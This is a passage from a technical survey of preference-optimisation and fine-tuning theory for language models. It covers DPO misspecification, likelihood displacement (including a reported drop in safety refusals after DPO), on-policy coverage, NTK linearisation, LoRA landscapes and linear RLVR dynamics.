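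If nearly all the data compare the first response with the third, DPO ends near $\theta=1$. The probability of the best response then falls from 33% to 9%, and the expected reward falls from 1 to 0.85. With the same one-weight policy and the correct reward, RLHF would move to about $\theta=-1$, where the best response has a probability of 66% and the expected reward is 1.42. DPO lowers the expected reward here even with unlimited data, exact optimisation and a convex loss with a single minimum.

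The failure requires lopsided data. If the three comparisons are equally common, as they would be with pairs sampled from the reference policy, DPO moves to about $\theta=-0.43$ and the expected reward rises. If the other two pairs are equally common, the sign flips only when the harmful comparison makes up more than about 65% of the data. In their general analysis, Gopalan and colleagues replace the policy with a first-order approximation, which is accurate when $\beta$ is large. For a log-linear policy, differences in implied reward are already linear in the weights, so the example holds at any $\beta$.

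Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds a free variable to each training response's implied reward, so the policy alone no longer has to fit every preference label. A penalty keeps these variables close to reward changes that would leave the RLHF solution the same. Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before training on UltraFeedback, 27.1% after training with DPO, and 39.3% after training with AuxDPO.

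It is less clear that AuxDPO does better for the reason the theory gives. Gopalan and colleagues note that a language model typically has far more weights than there are preference pairs. If the gradients of the training responses' log-probabilities are also linearly independent, the constraint holds exactly only when every auxiliary variable is zero, which reduces AuxDPO to DPO. In that case, the linearised policy could also fit any labels on the training pairs, so misspecification would show up only on other responses. The gains would then have to come from the soft penalty, which lets the auxiliary variables absorb part of each label.

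### What whole-response features leave out

A language model chooses one token at a time, and Shi and colleagues show that this gives DPO a harder target than the reward model has. Before the last token, the optimal policy weights each candidate $a$ by $e^{q(a)/\beta}$, where

$$q(a)=\beta\log\,\mathbb E_{\text{continuations of } a \text{ under }\pi_{\text{ref}}}\; e^{r/\beta}.$$

A reward model only has to learn the reward $r$. DPO's policy also has to encode what the reference model would probably write next, so a reward that depends on a few features can require a policy that depends on all of them.

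They prove that a reward model can have a smaller error than DPO on a task with two-token responses, where the first token's reward depends on $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model that searches for the best set of $k$ features has an error of order $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. They cite measurements in which $k/d$ was between 4.2% and 7.5% for a reward model on frozen features. With 4,096 features, the reward model's error would be 1.6 to 2.9 times smaller than DPO's lower bound, ignoring constants.

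The lower bound for DPO also requires $n$ to be at least of order $d^2$, or about 17 million pairs with 4,096 features. Searching over sets of features is generally impractical, so the paper offers a second, computationally efficient estimator with an error of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. When $n$ exceeds $d^2$, this is larger than the $d/n$ lower bound for DPO, so the theorem doesn't show that the practical estimator beats DPO.

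The experiments support the broader claim. Shi and colleagues trained a DPO policy and a reward model from the same GPT-2-large checkpoint on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, and the reward model learned the preferences better than DPO as the data shrank. If the reward model was trained in the usual way, without a search for sparse features, DPO's harder target is a more likely cause of this difference than the sparsity in the theorem.

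### Coverage and fresh data

All these results depend on which responses the data contain. *Coverage* measures how well the data represent the responses that the trained or optimal policy would produce. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO on a fixed dataset has no performance guarantee unless the reference policy gives reasonable probability to every response that any policy in the class might produce. RLHF needs less coverage, because its KL penalty applies to the policy's own samples and stops it from producing responses that the reference policy never would. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that any dataset collected in advance is unlikely to cover enough for the strongest models. Gopalan and colleagues' example shows that coverage is not sufficient either, since its reference policy gives every response a probability of one third.

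*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) treats coverage as something that changes during training. It defines the coverage coefficient $C$ of a sampling policy as the smallest number such that, in every direction of feature space, the target policy's feature variance is at most $C$ times the sampling policy's. A lower $C$ means better coverage, and $C=1$ if the two policies agree.

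With two possible responses, $C$ is the ratio of how often the target policy and the sampling policy produce pairs containing both responses, which are the only informative pairs. If the sampling policy gives the good response 1% of the time, only 2% of its pairs are informative. A target policy that gives each response half the time would produce informative pairs 50% of the time, so $C$ is about 25.

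In on-policy DPO, each round samples a new batch of pairs from the current policy, labels them, and runs DPO to its minimum on that batch. The reference policy stays the same throughout. Because the batch is fixed while DPO trains on it, each round is a convex problem, unlike minimising the online loss discussed earlier.

Kim and colleagues' argument tracks the distance $r_k$ between the policy's weights and the target's after $k$ rounds. The bound on the next distance is

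$$r_{k+1}^2 = \frac{A}{n}\,C(r_k),$$

where $A$ collects constants and $C(r)$ is the worst coverage coefficient of any policy within distance $r$ of the target. A closer policy provides better data, and better data bring the next policy closer still. For log-linear policies with feature vectors no longer than 1, $C(r)$ is at most $e^{2r}$. Starting from $r_0=3$ and using this worst case, a batch large enough to halve the distance in the first round gives the following sequence.

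| Round | Distance to target | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 403 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 1.2 |

After that the distance barely changes, because the noise in a single batch limits the precision. If the initial policy had produced all four batches, the same formula would give a distance of 0.75.

Kim and colleagues also prove a lower bound for offline learning. Any method that uses only pairs from the initial policy needs, in the worst case, on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to come within distance $\varepsilon$ of the target, where $C$ is the coefficient at the maximum initial distance $R$. On-policy DPO needs on the order of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$ pairs, whichever is larger. For $R=5$, $C=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this means 100,000 pairs offline and about 3,900 on-policy, ignoring constants.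 The separation they call exponential concerns how the number of pairs needed to make up for poor coverage depends on $\varepsilon$. Once $\varepsilon$ is small, both totals grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$, and on-policy sampling reduces the number of pairs by a fixed factor of $C/R^2$.

The theorem assumes that the target policy is log-linear, that its features vary in every direction, that the weights are bounded, and that the labels follow the true Bradley–Terry probabilities. Its constants are also so large that, with 4,096 features and ordinary Euclidean distance, the guarantee requires more than $10^{10}$ pairs per round.

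### On-policy DPO in practice

Kim and colleagues first trained Pythia-1.4B to summarise text, with a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model choosing between summaries. On-policy DPO improved over five rounds, while DPO that made five passes over the first round's data stopped improving early and then got worse.

They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 32.0% before training and 41.3% after three passes of offline DPO. On-policy DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after rounds one, two and three.

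These experiments show that fresh data help, but they don't test the prediction that on-policy DPO needs fewer samples. On-policy DPO received new labels in every round while offline DPO reused one set, so some of the measured gain may come from having more data. The theorem compares how many labels each method needs to reach the same accuracy. An experiment to test it would give offline DPO three or five times as many pairs from the initial policy.

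The formula for the KL-penalised optimum also predicts what happens over repeated rounds when each round penalises distance from the previous round's policy instead of the original reference. If every round is solved exactly, $K$ rounds multiply the reference probabilities by $e^{Kr/\beta}$, which is the same as dividing $\beta$ by $K$, so the policy eventually collapses onto the highest-scoring response. Kim and colleagues tested this with REBEL, which fits differences in log-probability to differences in reward and uses the previous policy as its reference. Its win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracted the reward already learned kept improving, to 44.1%. These differences are in the predicted direction but are only about a percentage point.

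### Why preferred responses lose probability

The DPO margin can widen even while the preferred response loses probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the preferred responses' average log-probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report it.

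DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response even in a log-linear policy with one weight, $\theta$. Suppose the preferred response has feature 1, the rejected response has feature 0, and a third response, which never appears in the data, has feature 3. Training starts at $\theta=0$ with a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$. The DPO loss is $\log(1+e^{-\theta})$, so training raises $\theta$.

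| $\theta$ | DPO loss | Preferred | Rejected | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.231 | 0.140 | 0.629 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.844 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.980 |

The loss is convex and falls at every step, but the policy ends up almost always giving a response that appears in none of the preference comparisons.

The cause is visible in the gradients. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. A small DPO step moves the weights along $g_w-g_l$, so the preferred response becomes less likely when

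$$g_w\cdot(g_w-g_l)<0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad g_w\cdot g_l>\|g_w\|^2 .$$

For a log-linear policy, the gradient of a response's log-probability is its feature vector minus the average feature vector under the policy. At $\theta=0$ the average feature in the example is 4/3, so $g_w=-1/3$ and $g_l=-4/3$. Their product, 4/9, exceeds $g_w^2=1/9$, so the preferred response loses probability from the first step.

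When each response has its own logit, a step on one pair always makes the preferred response more likely, because it raises that response's logit and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount. Displacement on a single pair, where the preferred response becomes less likely, therefore requires shared weights. It also requires responses outside the pair, since with only two responses a wider margin means a more likely preferred response. Missing data matter too. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO over all policies has exactly one optimum when every response has some chance of being sampled for comparison.

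The gradient condition applies to any network for a small enough step, without assuming convexity. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a formula of this kind for general policies and finds that the probability lost by the rejected response goes to other responses according to their initial probabilities and the similarity of their gradients. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measured this kind of spillover in a one-pair experiment, where a single gradient step made the preferred response and its paraphrases more likely but hardly changed the probability of unrelated responses.

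### Displacement in language models

Razin and colleagues looked for displacement in the simplest setting they could build. They fine-tuned a model to give the preferred one-word answer to a prompt asking whether it agrees with a statement, then ran DPO on that single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Some answers that gained |
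|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

In the third row, the probability moved to another way of writing the same answer, which is harmless. In the other rows, some of it moved to answers with the opposite meaning.

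The log-linear model fits this experiment unusually well. When responses are single tokens and only the final hidden state changes, the policy is log-linear, with the hidden state as its weights and each token's row of the output layer as that token's features. The rows for "No" and "Never" are similar, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what makes "No" a negative answer. The difference may point towards "Yes". Razin and colleagues' theorem contains the same inner products between rows, and also covers training of the output layer.

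For longer responses they derived a score from the hidden states. Let $S_w$ and $S_l$ be the sums of the final hidden states along the preferred and rejected responses. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\text{CHES} = S_w\cdot S_l-\|S_w\|^2 .$$

This is the gradient condition with summed hidden states in place of gradients. The derivation treats every hidden state as a free variable, which is not true of any transformer, and sets several coefficients to 1. The score still predicted displacement well when Razin and colleagues trained models on 512-pair groups from UltraFeedback that had different scores. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, an earlier explanation, did not predict in which groups it would fall.

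### When safety training reduces refusals

Displacement matters most when the unseen responses are dangerous. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse the unsafe prompts in SORRY-Bench. For each prompt, they sampled two responses from the model and labelled a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal. The models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the preferred one.

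DPO then lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between helpfulness and safety does not explain the drop.

The one-weight example gives a possible mechanism. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses are both refusals, the unseen response complies, and the feature measures directness. The two refusals share whatever makes them refusals, so training on this pair only makes the policy more direct. If the compliant response is the most direct of the three, the share of refusals falls from 67% to 16% as $\theta$ goes from 0 to 1.

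One remedy is to add an SFT loss on the preferred responses. In the example, giving it the same weight as the DPO loss stops training at about $\theta=0.09$, where the preferred response keeps a probability of 32%. For the chat models, Razin and colleagues found that filtering the data worked better. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall in refusals. Pairs of two refusals tended to have high scores, as the mechanism predicts.

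A model that treats each response as a single unit cannot describe how displacement is spread across the tokens within it. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that much of the displacement comes from a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply. When a regularisation term aimed at low-probability tokens was added to DPO, the preferred responses stayed about as likely as before.

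If the unseen response in the three-response example has the feature −3 instead of 3, the DPO loss is still the same function of $\theta$, so gradient descent follows the same path at the same speed. But at $\theta=1$ the preferred response has a probability of 72% instead of 11%, and the unseen one has 1% instead of 84%. Convexity determines how the loss on the data behaves, but behaviour on everything else depends on the features, which the log-linear model takes as given. In a language model, the features come from pretraining, and post-training can change them.

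## Linearised fine-tuning

The log-linear policy takes its features as given, and its output-layer version leaves every earlier layer untouched. A linearised model lets every weight move and still has a convex SFT loss. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights at the start of post-training and $\delta=\theta-\theta_0$ their change. The linearised model replaces the network's logits $f(x;\theta)$ with their first-order Taylor expansion,

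$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\delta) = f(x;\theta_0) + J(x)\,\delta,$$

where $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. These logits are linear in $\delta$ apart from a constant, so any loss that is convex in the logits is also convex in $\delta$.

### Gradients as features

In the linearised model, an input's features are the gradients of the network's logits with respect to its weights. A model with 8 billion weights has 8 billion features for each logit, compared with 4,096 for a linear layer on a 4,096-dimensional hidden state. Training only the output layer is a special case, because the gradient of a logit with respect to its own output weights is the hidden state.

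The inner products of these gradients form the neural tangent kernel (NTK),

$$K(x,x') = J(x)\,J(x')^\top .$$

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a small gradient step on $x'$ changes the output on $x$. In the linearised model the NTK stays fixed during training, which makes the dynamics easy to solve. With half the squared error as the loss and very small steps, the vector $e$ of errors on the training examples obeys $\frac{de}{dt}=-Ke$, where $K$ is the matrix of NTK values between training examples. The part of the error along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\mu$ shrinks like $e^{-\mu t}$, so a part with eigenvalue 0.01 takes 100 times as long to learn as one with eigenvalue 1. In a real network the gradients change as the weights move, which is one form of feature learning.

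Linearising the logits does not make DPO convex, because the DPO loss is not convex in token logits. For DPO, one has to linearise the log-probability of each whole response and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. This gives

$$\pi_\delta(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,g_y\cdot\delta}, \qquad g_y=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta}(y\mid x)\big|_{\theta_0},$$

which is a log-linear policy with gradients as features, up to a fixed starting distribution. The results on forgetting and on preferred responses losing probability therefore carry over to any network, as long as its weights stay close enough to $\theta_0$.

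With billions of features and a few thousand examples, the data are usually separable, so the SFT loss (with one target per prompt) and the DPO loss have no finite minimiser. Training to convergence makes $\delta$ grow without bound, and the Taylor expansion no longer describes the network. Applying the linearised model to real fine-tuning therefore requires early stopping or a penalty on the size of $\delta$.

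### The error grows with the square of the distance

The two-weight network $f=ab$ shows how quickly the approximation fails. If both weights start at 1 and change by $d$, the linearised output is $1+2d$ and the true output is $(1+d)^2=1+2d+d^2$, so the error is $d^2$.

If the target is 1.1, the linear model gives $d=0.05$, so both weights become 1.05 and the true output is 1.1025. If the target is 4, it gives $d=1.5$, so both weights become 2.5 and the true output is 6.25. The second weight change is 30 times as large as the first, and its error is 900 times as large. The error rises from 2.5% to 75% of the intended change in output. For any smooth network, the error is at most a constant times $\|\delta\|^2$, although the constant may be very large.

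Putting the linear model's weights into the network is a stricter test than comparing two separately trained models. If the network itself trains from $(1,1)$ towards the target 4, it stops at $(2,2)$ and outputs exactly 4, as the linear model does, but its NTK has grown from 2 to 8. Agreement on training data is therefore weak evidence that a network stayed in its linear regime.

### When fine-tuning behaved like a kernel method

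The best-known test on language models, now mainly of historical interest, is in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022). They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in blanks in text, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. They defined kernel behaviour as training in which each update changes the output as the first-order expansion predicts and the gradients stay close to their initial values.

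A classifier that used only the initial NTK came close to the accuracy of fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and eight of these consistently showed kernel behaviour. The table gives accuracy with 64 examples per label and plain stochastic gradient descent.

| Task | Fine-tuning, % | Fixed kernel, % |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| AG News (topic) | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 68.7 | 60.4 |
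| SNLI (the same question, other data) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| TREC (type of question) | 93.2 | 77.8 |

The kernel came much closer to fine-tuning when the task was given as a prompt. In prompt-based fine-tuning, the model fills a blank in a sentence such as "This is ___" with a word like "great" or "terrible". Without a prompt, training adds a new classification layer, and the kernel fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap with a prompt was 3 points. Malladi and colleagues explain this with a theorem about very wide networks. If a prompt turns the task into one the pretrained model can almost do already, the initial errors are small, so the weights barely have to move. The prompt for TREC was only a colon, which carries little information about the task.

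Their thresholds, which they acknowledge setting by hand, were generous. A task counted as linear if the linearised model recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. It counted as having fixed features if the average relative change in the kernel's entries was below 2. The two-weight network would pass the second test even if its output grew from 1 to almost 3.

More data made linearity less common on some tasks. On SNLI, the linearised model passed on three of five datasets with 16 examples per label and on none with 64. The kernel could solve AG News, but fine-tuning with Adam did not show kernel behaviour on it, apparently because the learning rate that gave the best accuracy was too large for the linear regime. A developer's SFT run uses thousands of examples or more and trains the model to write long responses, so the study gives little reason to assume linearity there.

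### A penalty that keeps the weights close

In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) try to enforce the linear regime by adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ to the loss, which pulls the weights towards the pretrained weights $\theta_0$. Despite the title, they state that their analysis covers only fine-tuning with this explicit penalty.

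Their main theorem assumes squared loss and gradient descent with very small steps. Let $E$ be the size of the initial error on the training data, $L$ a bound on how fast the outputs change with the weights, and $L'$ a bound on how fast the gradients change. While the weights stay in the region where these bounds hold, the trained network and the linearised model differ on the training data after time $t$ by at most

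$$2L^2E\Big(\frac{4L'E}{\lambda}+1\Big)\Big(t-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\Big).$$

A large enough $\lambda$ keeps the weights in that region forever. The penalty also slows the bound's long-run growth to a constant rate, whereas the same argument without a penalty gives a bound that grows like $t^2$. The bound still becomes uninformative in a long run, because it eventually exceeds $2E$. The two models' outputs can never differ by more than $2E$, since neither model's training error rises above $E$.

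The "+1" remains even if $L'=0$, meaning that the network is exactly linear, because the proof compares a network trained with the penalty to a linear model trained without it. Raising $\lambda$ further therefore cannot shrink the bound to zero.

The experiments used RoBERTa-base with LoRA, the cross-entropy loss and AdamW. The CoLA task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. The distance is $\|\theta-\theta_0\|$, and the output gap is the difference between the network's outputs and the linearised model's.

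| Penalty $\lambda$ | CoLA (distance / output gap / accuracy) | SST-2 (distance / output gap / accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 / 1.06 / 74.6% | 0.29 / 1.71 / 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.35 / 1.12 / 79.6% | 0.34 / 2.30 / 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.61 / 1.27 / 80.2% | 0.52 / 3.22 / 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 / 1.28 / 80.2% | 1.59 / 3.40 / 92.4% |
| 0 | 0.96 / 1.47 / 79.7% | 2.52 / 2.79 / 91.6% |

Accuracy hardly drops until the penalty becomes very strong, which is useful in practice, but the evidence for linearity is much weaker. On CoLA, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 10 cuts the distance by a factor of 2.7. If the gap grew with the square of the distance, it would shrink by a factor of 7.5, but it shrinks by only a quarter. On SST-2, the run with no penalty moves furthest but has a smaller gap than the runs with $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$. Something other than distance must account for much of the gap, and the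 mismatch between penalised and unpenalised training is one possible cause.

The remaining gap isn't small either. On SST-2 with $\lambda=10$, the KL divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.43. If that is a per-example average, it is about the divergence between a model that gives a label 95% probability and one that gives it 54%.

### Does the kernel's spectrum predict performance?

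If fine-tuning is kernel regression, the eigenvalues of the NTK should indicate before training how well it will go. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues consider kernel regression with a regularisation constant $\sigma$, where the error remaining along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$ is $\sigma/(\sigma+\mu)$ times the target's component along that eigenvector. The largest and smallest eigenvalues therefore give lower and upper bounds on the training error. They propose the condition number $(\mu_{\max}+\sigma)/(\mu_{\min}+\sigma)$ as a predictor and estimate it from 32 examples.

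Across tasks, a higher condition number usually went with worse results. With LoRA on the first and last layers, the condition number was 9,490 for CoLA, 6,413 for SST-2, 5,899 for IMDb film reviews and 4,167 for Yelp reviews, and the training losses ranked in the same order. Estimating the kernel on Yelp took about 4 minutes, compared with almost 13 hours for fine-tuning.

The theorem doesn't explain this correlation. The smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero, so the condition number mostly depended on the largest one. A larger top eigenvalue lowers the predicted error along its eigenvector and doesn't change the upper bound, so the theorem doesn't predict worse performance. The correlation may reflect that some tasks are harder than others.

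The method is also meant to help choose which layers to fine-tune, which requires comparing options within one task. On Yelp, the condition number ranged from 39 to 4,167 depending on the choice of layers and matrices, while accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%.

### LoRA is nonconvex even in a linear model

LoRA learns a correction $X=AB^\top$ to a weight matrix, where $A$ and $B$ have only $r$ columns each and $r$ is called the rank. If the network is linear in $X$, the SFT loss is convex in $X$ but not in $A$ and $B$ together, because their entries multiply each other. For a $1\times1$ matrix, the correction is the product $ab$ from the two-weight network, with the same saddle at $(0,0)$.

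LoRA training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. The gradient for $A$ is then zero, so linearising in both factors at the starting point freezes $A$ and leaves a convex problem in $B$. Malladi and colleagues used this to argue that the gradient for $B$ is a random projection of the full gradient. For a large enough rank, random projection nearly preserves inner products, so LoRA has nearly the same NTK as full fine-tuning.

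Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, linearise only in the product $X$ and keep the interaction between $A$ and $B$. With $N$ training examples and $K$ outputs per example, they prove that full fine-tuning has a solution of rank at most about $\sqrt{2KN}$ (provided that a minimiser exists), and that LoRA has no bad local minima if

$$\frac{r(r+1)}{2} > KN .$$

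A stationary point without negative curvature is a global minimum if its factors leave at least one of the $r$ rank-one components unused, because if a better solution existed, the unused component would provide a direction of negative curvature. Counting dimensions then shows that when $r$ satisfies the condition and a small random perturbation is added to the loss, stationary points without negative curvature almost never use all $r$ components. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the unperturbed loss that developers use.

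In the paper's experiments, with $N=32$ and $K=2$, the condition requires a rank of at least 11. For language-model SFT with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a single target token requires a rank of 317, and 1,000 responses of 100 tokens each require a rank of about 100,000. Typical LoRA ranks are between 8 and a few hundred. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing to meet it doesn't mean that LoRA gets stuck.

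Jang and colleagues also found that runs with different ranks reached the same training loss, but lower ranks took longer. They suggest that a low rank creates plateaus or saddle points, which the theorem does not exclude.

### LoRA without linearisation

Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, drop the linear model. They assume instead that full fine-tuning has a global minimum $X_\star$ of low rank $r_\star$, and that the loss is well behaved around it. For every $X$ of rank at most $r$ within some distance of $X_\star$, the gradient must satisfy

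$$\big(\nabla f(X)-\nabla f(X_\star)\big)\cdot(X-X_\star)\;\ge\;\alpha\,\|X-X_\star\|^2,\qquad \alpha>0,$$

and the curvature along low-rank directions must be at most $\beta$. This is weaker than strong convexity, but it still makes the loss bowl-shaped as seen from $X_\star$.

If $\beta<2\alpha$, LoRA has no bad local minima within that distance. Most real losses are less evenly curved, and for them every stationary point without negative curvature in the region is either a global minimum or a solution that uses its full rank and lies far from $X_\star$. Kim and colleagues describe the second outcome as failing "loudly" because it can be detected. For example, if $\beta=10\alpha$, a bad solution's $r$-th singular value must be at least 20% of its $r_\star$-th. They argue that starting from $X=0$ with weight decay makes this outcome unlikely, since both favour small, low-rank corrections.

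The low-rank assumption depends on the weight decay. The minimiser found on SST-2 had rank 749 with no weight decay, 107 with a coefficient of 0.001, 5 with 0.005 and 1 with 0.1. The theorem may therefore not apply to a run without weight decay. Weight decay penalises the squared sizes of the factors, which, as in the two-weight network, amounts to a convex penalty on their product. Here that penalty is the sum of the product's singular values.

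Extra rank can compensate for uneven curvature. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) proves that no bad local minima remain if

$$\frac{r}{r_\star} > \Big(\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}\Big)^2,$$

where $\delta$, between 0 and 1, measures how uneven the curvature is along low-rank updates. In the usual definition, the curvature lies between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$ after rescaling. At $\delta=1/3$ the ratio of the two is 2, as at the edge of Kim and colleagues' favourable case, and any rank above $r_\star$ is enough. At $\delta=0.5$ LoRA needs more than 4 times $r_\star$, and at $\delta=0.9$ more than 324 times.

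These results describe where training can end but not how long it takes to get there. *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent* (2025) assumes only that the original loss is smooth and bounded below, and proves that the smallest gradient seen in $T$ steps shrinks at least as fast as $1/\log T$. Reducing that bound to a tenth of its value at 1,000 steps would take $10^{30}$ steps. LoRA works in practice, so real losses must have favourable structure that the theorem leaves out. Some of that structure may come from pretraining, but *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) points out that most LoRA theory treats the pretrained weights as random or unstructured.

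### Adding up fine-tuned changes

Researchers can also train and deploy the linearised model itself, in which case how well it approximates the network does not matter. They do this in task arithmetic, which fine-tunes a model separately on several tasks and adds the resulting weight changes, called task vectors, to the original weights.

In the two-weight network, adding either task vector, $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, to the starting point $(1,1)$ raises the output from 1 to 2. Adding both raises it to 4, because the weights multiply. In the linearised model, adding both raises it to 3, because each task vector adds 1 whether or not the other is present.

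Linearity also gives a simple formula for interference between tasks. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, show that adding a task vector $\tau$ changes the outputs on another task's data by an average squared amount of $\tau^\top G\,\tau$, where $G$ is the average of $J(x)^\top J(x)$ over that data. The other task's owner can compute $G$ once and share it instead of the data. Penalising $\tau^\top G\,\tau$ then limits interference from the new task vector. Because $G$ has a row and a column for every weight in the model, Porrello and colleagues approximate it layer by layer. They tested the method on both linearised and ordinary CLIP image models.

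### Nearly straight paths in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) seems to change a model's weights roughly linearly over training. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints from RLVR runs to fit a straight line to each weight as a function of the training step. Across 12 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the median $R^2$ (the share of a weight's variation that the line explains) was between 0.73 and 0.87. Lines fitted to the log-probabilities of individual tokens in a fixed set of texts had similar $R^2$ values.

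An $R^2$ of 0.7, their threshold for strong linearity, allows a lot of curvature. A weight that approaches its final value exponentially, covering half the distance in the first 14% of training and 99% by the end, has an $R^2$ of 0.74. Even a random walk with no drift has an average $R^2$ of about 0.44 when regressed on time, a classical result in statistics.

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports a much closer fit. Over 500 RLVR steps on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, each weight tensor moved mostly along a single direction, and for most tensors the distance along it grew linearly, with an $R^2$ above 0.98. This is also less conclusive than it looks, because a random walk's position along its leading direction in many dimensions follows part of a sine wave, which a straight line fits with an $R^2$ of 0.96, or 0.99 after subtracting the walk's average position.

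Extrapolation is a better test for drift, because a random walk's past steps don't predict its later direction. Wang and colleagues extended a line through the weights at steps 0 and 300. The extrapolated weights' accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, improved until about step 900 and then fell. Alternating 20 real training steps with 100 extrapolated ones reached 38% accuracy after 180 real steps, whereas ordinary training needed 1,100. The weights therefore drift in a consistent direction for hundreds of steps.

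Wang and colleagues attribute the straightness to RLVR's noisy training signal, which they think lets only frequent, consistent patterns accumulate. The fit remained good with a tenfold higher learning rate and with plain gradient descent, which suggests that neither low learning rates nor Adam's smoothing explains it. Their comparison with SFT is less convincing because the SFT run, which had a median $R^2$ of 0.43, used a different model and dataset and a learning rate 1,000 times higher than most of the RLVR runs.

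To test the noise explanation, they flipped the sign of the loss on randomly chosen tokens during SFT, and the median $R^2$ rose to 0.58. But flipping signs also shrinks the average gradient, halving it if 25% of the signs flip. Training then covers a shorter piece of the same curve, which looks straighter. An SFT run with a lower learning rate and no added noise would distinguish the two explanations.

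### Linear in time is not linear in the weights

A straight path over training steps doesn't imply that the network behaves like its linearisation. The two-weight network gives examples of how the two come apart:

- If both weights grow at a constant rate from $(1,1)$, the path is perfectly straight, but the output is quadratic in time.
- If an exactly linear model trains on squared error, its weights approach their final values exponentially, so they do not move at a constant rate.
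- If only $a$ grows, from $(1,1)$ to $(2,1)$, both the weights and the output change linearly in time. The NTK still grows from 2 to 5.

The last example is the closest to what Wang and colleagues measured. They found that both weights and log-probabilities drift roughly linearly, which is evidence that the network is close to linear along the path it took. The convex theory needs the gradients to stay fixed, but this result doesn't show that they did, and Wang and colleagues did not measure the NTK. Their theorem doesn't show it either, because it assumes a nearly constant gradient for every response. They justify this assumption by citing Malladi and colleagues, whose experiments used small classification datasets and a model with 125 million parameters.

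One of their measurements helps to choose between convex models. In a representative layer, they split the change in the output into parts due to the change in the layer's weights, the change in its input, and the product of the two changes. The product was negligible, as linearisation requires. Most of the change came from the input, so the hidden states changed during RLVR, which is possible in a linearised model but not in one with frozen hidden states.

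The learning-rate experiments described earlier are evidence against linearisation in SFT. Runs with large and small learning rates reached the same loss but produced different models, which would not happen in a linearised model trained by gradient descent on squared error. SFT uses cross-entropy and usually Adam, so the result does not strictly rule out linearisation, but it suggests that the runs with large learning rates changed features that a linearised model holds fixed.

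## Whether real training runs behave like convex problems

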